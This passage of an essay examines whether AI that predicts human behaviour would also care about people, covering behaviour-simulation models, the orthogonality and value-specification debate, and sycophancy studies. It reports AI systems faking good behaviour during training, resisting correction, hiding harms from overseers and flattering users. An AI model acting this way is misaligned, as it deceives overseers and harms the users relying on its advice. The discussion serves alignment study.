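Critics in a news article by O'Grady (2025) point out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and react at superhuman speed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism for it. Lucas's critique gives even a council that only wants good forecasts a reason to want a mechanism, because without one it is hard to know which patterns will hold under a new policy.

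The most encouraging later result comes from *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), in which AI agents developed theories of human choice from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. The study tested these theories in ten separate human experiments and found that they could generalise to real people. So Centaur's simulated choices contain some information about people, despite the errors that Namazova and colleagues found.

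### Chiron and simulated populations

A council often cares more about how a population will respond than how any one person will. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a model called Chiron to predict both. Its training and test data cover 36 behavioural domains, mostly questionnaires and personal writing, and 78 social science experiments. Ye and colleagues compared Chiron with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the Qwen model they built it from.

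For the population tests, each model generated answers for thousands of imaginary participants in 15 experiments that Chiron had not trained on. Ye and colleagues then compared the effects in the simulated and human data. They measured effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups (the standard deviation).

Suppose a council sends some residents a letter about a new shelter, and average support rises from 4.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation is 1.6, the effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.4/1.6, or 0.25, which is small. Now suppose an AI system simulates the same residents and gets both averages right, but the simulated answers vary so little that the standard deviation is only 0.2. Then d is 2.0, and the council may conclude that the letter is far more persuasive than it is.

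The leading models made errors of this kind. Across 25 effects, Chiron's estimates of d were off by 0.224 on average, 82% to 94% less than those of the three leading models, which were off by 1.254 to 3.895. Chiron's error was about 72% lower than that of the Qwen model it started from, which was off by 0.798. Chiron also got the direction of an effect right 90.5% of the time, compared with 79% to 83% for the other four models.

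Chiron's caution led it to miss more real effects than the other models did. It detected only 20, compared with 29 to 31 for the others. But it correctly reported no significant effect in 14 cases where the human experiment had found none, and the other models did so in only two to five.

These experiments test what people would do if something changed, which is the level that matters most for comparing policies. But they changed the wording or details of written scenarios, many about work, and recorded how participants answered questions about them. A resident who ticks "support" after reading about a shelter may still object when construction starts next door.

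### Simulating one person

Researchers who simulate particular people often start from what those people have said about themselves. Park and colleagues (2024) used interview transcripts to build AI agents that imitated the people interviewed. Researchers could then compare an agent's answers to questions with the person's own.

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, so researchers often report normalised accuracy, which is a model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. Suppose a woman takes a survey twice, two weeks apart, and gives the same answer to 80% of the questions. If a model matches 68% of her answers, its normalised accuracy is 0.68/0.80, or 0.85. This adjustment is fair because a model shouldn't be penalised for failing to predict her changes of mind.

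A normalised accuracy of 0.85 in this example doesn't mean that the model got 85% of her answers right, and a model could get that score without any information about her. If 68% of all respondents give the most common answer to each question, always picking that answer would also score 0.85 on average. Scores can also exceed 1. Someone who says "yes" to a question 90% of the time, at random, will repeat her own answer only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so a model that always says "yes" scores 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

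Ye and colleagues gave Chiron part of what each person had written or answered, and had it predict answers they had withheld, such as how much someone would enjoy maintaining employee records. Its raw accuracy averaged 50.4% across 29 domains, compared with 38% to 42% for the other models. How impressive this is depends partly on how often those people would give the same answers if asked again.

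Ye and colleagues didn't compare Chiron with people who knew the participants. The model premise is about matching capable people, so the most useful comparison would be with someone like the drinker's sister. Even the best AI system could model him less accurately than she does.

### Too alike, too Western and too rational

Simulated people tend to vary less than real people, and newer general-purpose models have not fixed this. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the three leading models estimated effect sizes less accurately than the smaller Qwen model. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the training that makes chatbots helpful and agreeable, which pushes models towards typical responses by rewarding answers that most people like. They also cite earlier work in which models reduced members of a group to a stereotype. A council that simulated its homeless residents this way might design a shelter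 for the average resident and never learn that a minority will refuse any place that doesn't take dogs.

AI models make people look more alike than they are, and training aimed at this problem partly helps. When models estimated personality traits from people's Reddit posts, the leading models' estimates had about 40% as much spread as the people's own reports. Estimates from Chiron, which had this training, had 57% as much.

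Cultural skew in these models begins with their training data. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's data lean heavily towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. In *HumanLLM*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on everyday posts and reviews from Reddit, Twitter, Blogger and Amazon, which are closer to ordinary life than the slot machine games in Centaur's data, but they removed all text that wasn't in English.

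An early example of this skew's effects comes from *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which examined how a 2021 version of GPT-3 summarised texts from several cultures. The model recast Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. Current models may well avoid such crude mistakes. Tong and colleagues found little difference between Chinese and English versions of their theory-of-mind questions, but these were translations of the same questions, so the result reveals little about whether a model understands different values. Ye and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which simulations only weakly captured how preferences differ between countries. It is therefore doubtful that newer models have solved this problem.

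The evidence on strategic situations is more mixed. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI players try to pick the same word from a list without communicating. Suppose one player is a nurse, the other is a chef, and the list is "syringe", "oven", "gloves" and "house". If each knows the other's job, "gloves" is a sensible choice, since both use them. If only the nurse knows the other's job, she should pick "oven", because the chef has no reason to think of nurses. If neither knows, "house" is the best bet.

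Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect when at least one player knew the other's job. Most of the 14 models, many of them small, did badly in the harder of these cases, where only one player knew, often because they treated their own knowledge as shared. When neither player knew, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. So the strongest models have become much better at taking into account what a partner knows, but their partners were other AI models, and people may choose differently.

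Another problem is that models can be more consistent than the people they simulate. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had models play the court in historical London trials and revealed the evidence in stages. By default, large models roughly followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Earlier research shows that many people don't. One formula for how people differ is:

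new odds = (strength of the evidence)^β × (old odds)^α

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that the defendant is guilty, or odds of 1 to 4, and then hears testimony that is eight times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. By Bayes' rule the odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. A juror who underreacts to evidence, with a β of 0.5, multiplies the odds by only about 2.8 and ends up at 41%, still leaning towards innocent. Large models could imitate either juror when Cheng and colleagues put the rule in the prompt, but somebody would first have to know which rule fits which juror.

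Unfamiliar questions also remain hard. Chiron scored 52.2% in the 25 domains where it had trained to predict answers, about ten percentage points ahead of the best rival. In four other domains it scored 39.1%, only two points ahead. Those four domains may be harder, since the rivals' scores also fell. But Chiron lost most of its lead even though all four consisted of questionnaires and none involved anything as unfamiliar as a new law or a lost job.

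### From answers to needs

Getting better at predicting survey answers could make a system worse at noticing some needs, because of adaptive preferences. If the cider drinker ticks "satisfied" on a survey about his life, a model that predicted "dissatisfied" because he is lonely and ill would be marked wrong.

Some self-reports are still useful evidence of need. Chiron is one of the few systems here that come close to identifying needs, because it estimates depression, anxiety and other traits and states from what people write. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's own questionnaire scores, better than the leading models' 0.32 to 0.35. They therefore account for roughly 15% of the differences between people (0.39 squared). That might help a clinic decide whom to call first, but it is far too weak to decide what any one person needs.

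Laboratory games have less to do with people's needs. A player who keeps choosing the worse slot machine loses a few points, but his health, friendships and rent aren't at stake. The games reveal general habits, such as how quickly people learn from losses, which probably also matter outside the laboratory. But researchers would have to test whether a model that predicts these habits can also predict who will keep up with treatment or move from a tent into a flat.

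The model premise looks strongest where somebody has already described the situation in words. Given a fair account of the drinker's life, a current model could probably suggest what he feels and what might help him about as well as most people could. The premise looks weaker where the system must find out the facts for itself, or predict how he in particular would respond to something new. A good test would be to give a system and his caseworker the same file, ask both what he needs and what he would do if offered a dry flat, and then make him the offer. Showing whether acting on the answers helped him would still take a trial that measures benefit. To find out what he would endorse after reflection, researchers would also have to give him the facts and time to think, and ask him again a few months later.

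## Knowing what people want and caring about it

A system could predict the cider drinker's behavior better than his sister does and still not help him. A drinks company with the same forecasts might send him a discount code at six o'clock, when his resolve usually fails. However well a system understands people, the motive premise, that it would use this understanding for their benefit, needs separate support.

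Researchers have argued for two decades about whether a machine that knows what people want would also care about them. They have mostly had in mind machines far more capable than people. In this debate, caring means that people's welfare would guide the machine's actions, even if the machine felt nothing.

### Hibbard's argument and Muehlhauser's reply

Bill Hibbard argued in 2012 that any machine clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to learn human values. People learn what others value by spending a long time close to them, so he expected machines much more intelligent than people to learn this too. He made the argument in a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI).

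Hibbard didn't think anyone would have to write those values down. Linguists had spent generations formulating rules of language, but programs based on those rules worked poorly. Programs that learned from large amounts of real text did better, and he expected the same to be true of values. Language models have largely proved him right about the learning.

Muehlhauser agreed that such a machine could learn human values, but replied that it wouldn't necessarily care about them. It might study what people value only to manipulate them. He thought a huge number of possible goals would lead a superintelligent machine to wipe people out, and very few would lead it to look after them.

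Hibbard answered that every reasonable person rates human extinction as the worst possible outcome, so a machine that ran on any sensible combination of human values would avoid it. Muehlhauser pointed out that some people think there are fates worse than death, and that people would hate many futures in which humanity survives, such as life in a zoo. A more basic problem is that Hibbard's answer assumes a machine that already acts on human values, when the disagreement was about how anyone would get one. Hibbard conceded that he had no proof and that they had different intuitions. He worried more about AI that would serve a few rich and powerful people.

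The motive premise also requires more than an AI that avoids causing extinction. A machine that would never wipe out humanity might still do nothing to help the drinker alone in his damp room.

### Loosemore's confused nanny

Muehlhauser suggested that a superintelligent machine with the goal of maximising human happiness might find it easier to rewire people's brains, so that they were happiest sitting in jars, than to build a world that suited them. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) objected that we would doubt the sanity of any person who proposed this, and found it odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent.

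Hibbard had made a similar objection in 2006 to a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces and then filled the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

Loosemore turned the objection into a fuller argument:

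1. A very capable machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are fuzzy and it can't search every possibility.
2. If it plans to put everyone on a dopamine drip and its programmers protest, their protest is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. A machine that goes ahead anyway must be treating its own conclusions as infallible, which contradicts what it knows about itself.
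4. An intelligent machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. One that couldn't notice would be too confused to be dangerous.

The third step fails because a machine can accept that its programmers never wanted the drip and still go ahead, if their wishes don't guide it. Likewise, the marketing manager at the drinks company can learn that the drinker wishes he could stop, and still keep selling him cider without contradicting himself.

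Loosemore's argument does work for a machine whose goal is to do what its programmers *meant* by happiness. That machine would have to treat their protest as evidence that it had misunderstood them. Yudkowsky had considered giving a machine this kind of goal, but worried that it might rewire its programmers to keep them satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone without checking first. It wouldn't if it were strictly forbidden to act without checking, but it might if its programmers' satisfaction were just another score for it to raise.

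Loosemore also thought that these scenarios assumed the wrong kind of machine, one that reasons logically from an explicit statement of its goal. He expected capable machines to work more like brains, in which huge numbers of small parts reach a decision together, with no single statement of the goal that the machine could take too literally. He noted that nobody had built a human-level machine of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion working brains already existed. Today's neural networks look more like the machines he expected. But con artists and nurses have the same kind of brain, so a brainlike design doesn't guarantee that a machine will care about anyone.

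### Can any mind have any goal?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general version of Muehlhauser's reply the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defines it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a mind pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

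One objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly good and then want it. Bostrom's first reply relies on David Hume's view that a belief never moves anyone to act unless they also have a desire. But the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths.

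Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at arranging his week so that all the agony fell on Tuesday.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares give a further argument in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine someone who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed their family, and who becomes very good at working out how to make them. Another mind could do the same calculations and make the cubes for no further reason. Such a mind could "ace a written exam on ethics" without its answers affecting what it did.

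A machine like this would satisfy the model premise but not the motive premise, so the first doesn't imply the second. But Bostrom's thesis only concerns which minds are possible, and a machine that passes the exam and also acts on its answers is possible too. Bostrom notes that his thesis doesn't imply that any particular goal is easy to give a machine, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the difficulty of doing so is a separate question. Whether the motive premise is likely depends on how machines get their goals.

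### The burning building

In Yudkowsky's best-known story on this subject, from 2007, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in because you use a wheelchair. You can make a wish with a device called an Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until it gets an outcome that scores well on a measure you choose. It doesn't understand English, so you select your mother in its scanner and set it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

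You could add a condition that the building must not explode, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. You want her alive, unburned and not terrified, and you would accept the death of the family dog but not of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality. A genie that shared your morality wouldn't need a wish, because it would already be trying to do what you should have asked for.

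The more strongly the pump favors outcomes that move your mother further, the more likely the wish is to go badly. The chance of ending up with an outcome is proportional to its original probability times the chance that the pump keeps it instead of resetting. Suppose that without the pump, firefighters have a 10% chance of leading her out to the pavement and the explosion has a one-in-a-million chance, so the rescue is 100,000 times as likely. If the pump is only twice as likely to keep the explosion, because it carries her further, she will almost certainly be rescued. If the pump is a billion times as likely to keep it, the explosion becomes 10,000 times as likely as the rescue.

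These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a modestly capable system with a slightly wrong goal may do little harm, while an extremely powerful one with the same goal could be lethal. This is somewhat reassuring for people who hope for help from human-level AI rather than superintelligence.

The story is about how much detail a goal has to contain before it is safe to pursue. The pump doesn't understand anything, and Yudkowsky has since added a note denying that the story was ever about whether AI could understand people.

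### The goal comes before the understanding

A superintelligent machine might know what we meant by a wish but not care, so we couldn't rely on simply telling it to do what we meant. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, raised this difficulty in "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care," his reply to an early version of Loosemore's argument.

Bensinger's argument depends on the order of events. Programmers first write a simple system that can improve itself, and they must give it a goal while it is still too simple to understand them. If they get the goal slightly wrong, the system keeps pursuing it as it becomes more capable, even after it fully understands what they intended, because the mistaken goal gives it no reason to switch to theirs. Bostrom argues that it would even have a reason to resist correction. A machine whose goal is to make titanium cubes can predict that there will be fewer cubes if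 someone changes that goal.

The programmers might try to get round this by telling the simple system to adopt better values as soon as it can understand them. But this instruction is itself a goal, and "better values" means nothing to a system that doesn't yet understand people. The programmers would have to write a test for better values, and a mistake in the test could be as serious as a mistake in the original goal.

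Some of these steps assume that somebody writes the goal by hand. The owner of the Outcome Pump does, which is why it matters that she can't list everything she values. Bensinger's argument about timing also depends on the system getting its goal before it can understand language. Modern developers reverse that order, first training a model on an enormous amount of human writing and then training it to be helpful.

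The other steps don't depend on hand-written goals. A machine can also learn the wrong goal, so Muehlhauser's reply and the orthogonality thesis still apply. Bostrom's point about resisting correction applies too, provided the machine has lasting goals of its own. MIRI's researchers had considered learned goals well before ChatGPT. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", which may not be what its programmers intended, and then discussed how a system could learn what to value from labelled examples.

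### What language models changed

If you ask a language model to compare two ways of getting your mother out of a burning building, an explosion that throws her clear and a firefighter who leads her down the back stairs, it will prefer the firefighter, although nobody gave it a list of what you value. Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this ability should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic.

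Barnett's argument is about value specification, giving a machine a usable measure of which outcomes people would judge good. He accepts that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand human values. But a machine could understand those values and still lie about them or not disclose them, whereas anyone could ask GPT-4 which outcomes were good and get answers nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. He expected developers would soon be able to use such a model as an adequate "human value function".

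Barnett argued that MIRI had expected this to be hard, quoting a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI because Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail this way. He said explicitly that a good measure of value doesn't make a system care about maximising it.

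A year later Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, instead of following the words to an absurd extreme. This is more relevant to the motive premise than GPT-4's answers to ethical questions are, because it concerns what the systems do.

### The replies from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting human judgments. He said the complexity of human values matters because it makes it harder to get those values into the part of the system that chooses its actions. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well be used in the machine but don't remove the main obstacle to building it.

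People who share his view often explain the difference by how training corrects mistakes. Training tends to remove false beliefs about people because they lead to wrong predictions, but it may not penalise a wrong goal. A system whose goal is to make titanium cubes can behave well until training ends if it predicts that its developers would retrain it for revealing that goal. Optimists reply that developers can penalise bad behaviour just as they penalise bad predictions. However, developers can only penalise behaviour they recognise as bad, and a system that is pretending doesn't show them any.

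Soares thought that GPT-4's answers to ethical questions did not address the difficult part of value specification, which is finding something that stays good when a very powerful system pursues it. Suppose a council uses a language model to score housing plans, and one plan in a million gets a top score even though it would be a disaster. Staff who compare ten plans will almost certainly not see such a plan. A system that searches ten million would find about ten on average, and since it picks the highest-scoring plan, it may well choose one of them.

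Soares also compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a stranger and asking what is good. We could always have connected a machine to a telephone, and nobody thought that would solve the problem. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a stranger would know little about the situation and would be far too slow to check every step of a complicated plan, while a language model can read the whole plan and check it as the system goes along.

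Barnett seems right that language models have removed the problem in the burning-building story, at least for ordinary requests. Nobody has to list what a housing adviser should avoid. But this progress mostly strengthens the model premise. It supports the motive premise only if systems reliably act on the judgments they can report.

### Stated and idealised values

The two sides also mean different things by "human values". Barnett means roughly what people say when asked to judge an outcome. When Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the best possible goal for a superintelligence, they usually mean something closer to what people would want after idealised reflection. In Yudkowsky's version, *coherent extrapolated volition*, a machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish they were.

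A language model is good evidence about the values people state. For example, it can predict that most people would advise the drinker to cut down. It is much harder to predict what he would want after a month of reflection, which might be no cider at home but two pints with his friends on Fridays. Predicting what humanity as a whole would want after reflection is harder still, and there are no known correct answers to train a model on.

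How much this matters depends on what the system is for. A council that follows its residents' stated values can change course next year if they change their minds, but a machine that permanently reshapes the world may leave nobody able to do so. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, gives as one example of failure a machine that governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much wiser people become.

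Barnett regards coherent extrapolated volition as an ideal to hope for, but he thinks a machine with ordinary human judgment would be good enough to avoid catastrophe. Yudkowsky also says, in a passage that Barnett quotes, that he would settle for an AI that reliably obeyed "please don't disassemble literally everyone", but he argues that current techniques can't deliver even that. The two sides often talk past each other because they use different definitions, but they would still disagree about an AI's motives if they agreed on a definition.

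### Does learning from people make a machine care?

Current optimists base their case less on AI's intelligence and more on how developers train it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that language models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in training. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to evolution, which shaped people to pass on their genes but left them wanting other things. Carlsmith replies that evolution had no way to make our ancestors care about genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. A language model already has the concept of honesty when its developers start training it to be honest.

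Carlsmith accepts that a system can have a concept without being motivated by it. He argues only that the concept is more likely to shape the system's motives if the system has it early. He was about to start a job at Anthropic when he published the essay, though he wrote that he was speaking for himself.

In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a different reason why early training might work. A small child tries to steal a cookie, and his parents punish him. He could learn "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". But five-year-olds are bad at judging when they will get caught, so the second rule keeps failing him. He settles on the first and may never reconsider it, even when he is old enough to steal successfully. If AI systems learn this way, developers should teach them honesty while the systems are still too unskilled to deceive anyone.

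Yudkowsky answered that the Soviet Union had tried and failed to shape a new kind of person by training people as if they had no innate instincts. He was suggesting that punishment acts on instincts the child already has. An AI system might lack them, so the same punishments could teach it something else.

Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how good an AI's motives have to be. He accepts that a machine with slightly wrong long-term goals would probably create a worthless future if it pursued them as hard as possible. But he thinks developers should avoid building machines that try to optimise the future, and should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as deceiving their users or resisting shutdown. A system can do this reliably even if its reasons are strange. He compares such a system to software that recognises cats in photographs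 well enough to be useful, although it sometimes fails on images that would never fool a person.

For a housing adviser, this standard is much easier to meet than sharing all of human morality. It also changes what the motive premise requires. A system that safely follows instructions will help homeless people only if somebody tells it to. The mayor who wants to clear the camps without bad press could also give it instructions, and unless the system refuses, it would serve the mayor rather than the people living there.

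Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a machine can care about people partly, or in almost the right way, and still do them no good. A system that behaves nicely 95% of the time may have many different reasons for behaving well, so it isn't necessarily 95% nice. They imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and say it might repeat the same "best" day forever.

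They also doubt that a machine with a little concern for people would leave us a small but pleasant corner of the universe. Suppose it has a faint preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish with no safeguards, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences would also affect how it treated us. People who love nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, and a machine fond of people might similarly want to change us.

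These examples all involve a machine that is powerful enough to remake the world and that nobody can stop. By contrast, a housing adviser that cared about homeless people in a slightly odd way would produce some odd plans, and the council would reject them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that developers wouldn't have to list every human value, because developers could in principle build a machine that wants to do what we mean. But they don't think anyone can do this with current methods, which grow AI systems through training without showing developers clearly what is inside. They consider it even more important that a machine let people correct it, and they expect this to become harder to ensure as machines become more capable.

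Carlsmith also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on a superintelligence's strange motives to keep it from seizing power. He hopes that less capable systems will follow instructions safely enough to help researchers solve the problem first. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a similar path, in which AI systems about as capable as people build slightly more capable successors that they can still trust, and the successors do the same.

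### What would change their minds

Optimists count ordinary good behaviour by AI systems as evidence for their view, especially in situations unlike those in training. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* describes current models as "really nice and somewhat naive", and argues that they have stayed that way as training pressure has increased. Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat each alarming incident as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the many uneventful conversations as a sign that it is easy. AI systems going rogue in pursuit of strange long-term goals would worry him more than the bad behaviour he had seen so far. He had not yet seen a convincing case of this, but thought that could change quickly.

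Yudkowsky and Soares say that a system's good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do once it is smarter and has far more options. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes a similar argument, that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman.

Barnett was willing to bet that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. When he asked Soares what models would still be unable to do, Soares suggested training one only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should be for. Soares didn't expect it to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. But he considered this test only loosely related to the ability that mattered, and a model could pass both his test and Barnett's without caring about anyone.

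A test of an AI's motives has to show whether it would still behave well when it thinks nobody can check. Suppose an AI that advises a council on housing works out that its best plan will push forty families into sleeping in their cars, and that the council will reject the plan if it finds out. The AI's past honesty is weak evidence that it will tell the council if the council could always have checked its forecasts. Researchers would learn more by asking it for a forecast that it has good reason to think nobody can check, while secretly knowing the right answer themselves, and seeing whether it mentions the families.

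## Whether AI systems act on what they understand

Suppose the housing adviser's forecast leaves out the forty families who will end up sleeping in their cars. The council could not tell from the forecast whether the adviser failed to predict this, which would count against the model premise, or predicted it and left it out, which would count against the motive premise.

Researchers can tell these failures apart by asking the system afterwards what the user wanted, showing the same facts to a fresh copy that has no task to finish, or changing one fact to see whether the system acts differently. Here, saying that a system "knew" something means only that it gave the right answer in a check like these, not that it was conscious of anything.

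### Approval and benefit

Developers often train chatbots using a preference model, a second AI system that has learned from people's ratings to predict which replies they will like. Training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies that the preference model scores highly. These scores mostly reflect whether people like a reply. They can easily miss whether it helps them, because that may take months to find out and usually nobody checks.

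Suppose the cider drinker has cut down from two litres a day to one and asks a chatbot whether his drinking is now under control. It could congratulate him and leave it there, or it could say that he has made progress but is still drinking enough to damage his liver. Here are some invented scores for the two replies, along with two ways of combining them:

| Reply | Approval | Benefit | 70% approval, 30% benefit | 75% approval, 25% benefit |
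|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Candid | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.625 |

A system trained only on approval would give the flattering reply, because that reply has the higher approval score (0.8 versus 0.6). It would do this even if it could state all four scores correctly. It would understand what would help him, but its training would have given it no reason to act on that.

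Developers usually reward several things at once, as in the last two columns. The candid reply narrowly wins when approval has 70% of the weight, but the two replies tie at about 71%, and the flattering one wins at 75%. So a small change in what developers reward can reverse a system's behaviour without changing what it knows.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model told users what pleased them instead of what was true or good for them. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

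OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation a few days later. The company had started using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in training, and had made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is much like moving from the fourth column of the table to the fifth.

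OpenAI didn't report asking GPT-4o whether its flattery was good for people, so there is no direct evidence of what the model understood. But the company blamed the rewards used in training, and nothing in its account suggests that the model had become worse at understanding people. Most likely, it could have given better advice but had learned to flatter instead.

OpenAI made a similar mistake itself. Before the release, users who tried the new version liked it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, and the company followed the users' judgment. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

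### Advice about personal conflicts

GPT-4o's week of extreme sycophancy was an acute case of a common problem at the time. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on thousands of questions and statements about personal matters, and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science*. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

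Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

The researchers also tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with an AI model that either took their side or didn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

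The effects were larger in two experiments where participants only imagined being in a conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of the messages participants wrote to the other person in the candid condition included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. Whether participants thought the advice came from a person or an AI system made no significant difference to their judgments.

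Participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Training on ratings like these would push a model towards the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments have important limits. Cheng and colleagues compared replies that took the user's side with replies that disapproved. They had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as support, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study measured what people said they would do after one conversation, not whether they later made up with anyone.

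It is also unclear whether the 11 models recognized that the users were in the wrong. They had only the users' side of the story and may have accepted it. But the researchers could make a model behave either way for the live experiment, which suggests that models could give candid replies when something prompted them to. A better check would be to give a model the same story as told by the other person or by a stranger. If its reply blamed the user in those versions but excused them when they told the story themselves, ignorance would be a poor explanation.

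All of those models are now old, and newer ones seem to flatter less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the company's published report on the model's tests, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. Less flattery isn't always better, since discouraging the drinker when he has made real progress would also fail him.

### When users hand over their judgment

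A chatbot can also do exactly what someone asks and leave them worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The researchers, several of whom worked at Anthropic, used an AI model to rate whether each conversation could lead the user to believe something false, adopt value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

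Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

In one pattern, people asked Claude what to write to someone they were attracted to, and it gave them whole messages, including emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had written or coached them on, and often regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me". They had usually asked for this help repeatedly and accepted it with little resistance.

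It is hard to tell whether the model knew better here. These users told it what they wanted, and it complied. It may have missed what they needed or what they would endorse after reflection, since a single conversation reveals little about either. A man who asks for help with a message to his sister may be shy and only need the right words, or he may be avoiding a conversation he would rather have himself. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the *potential* for harm. Their findings give as much reason to worry about the model premise as about the motive premise.

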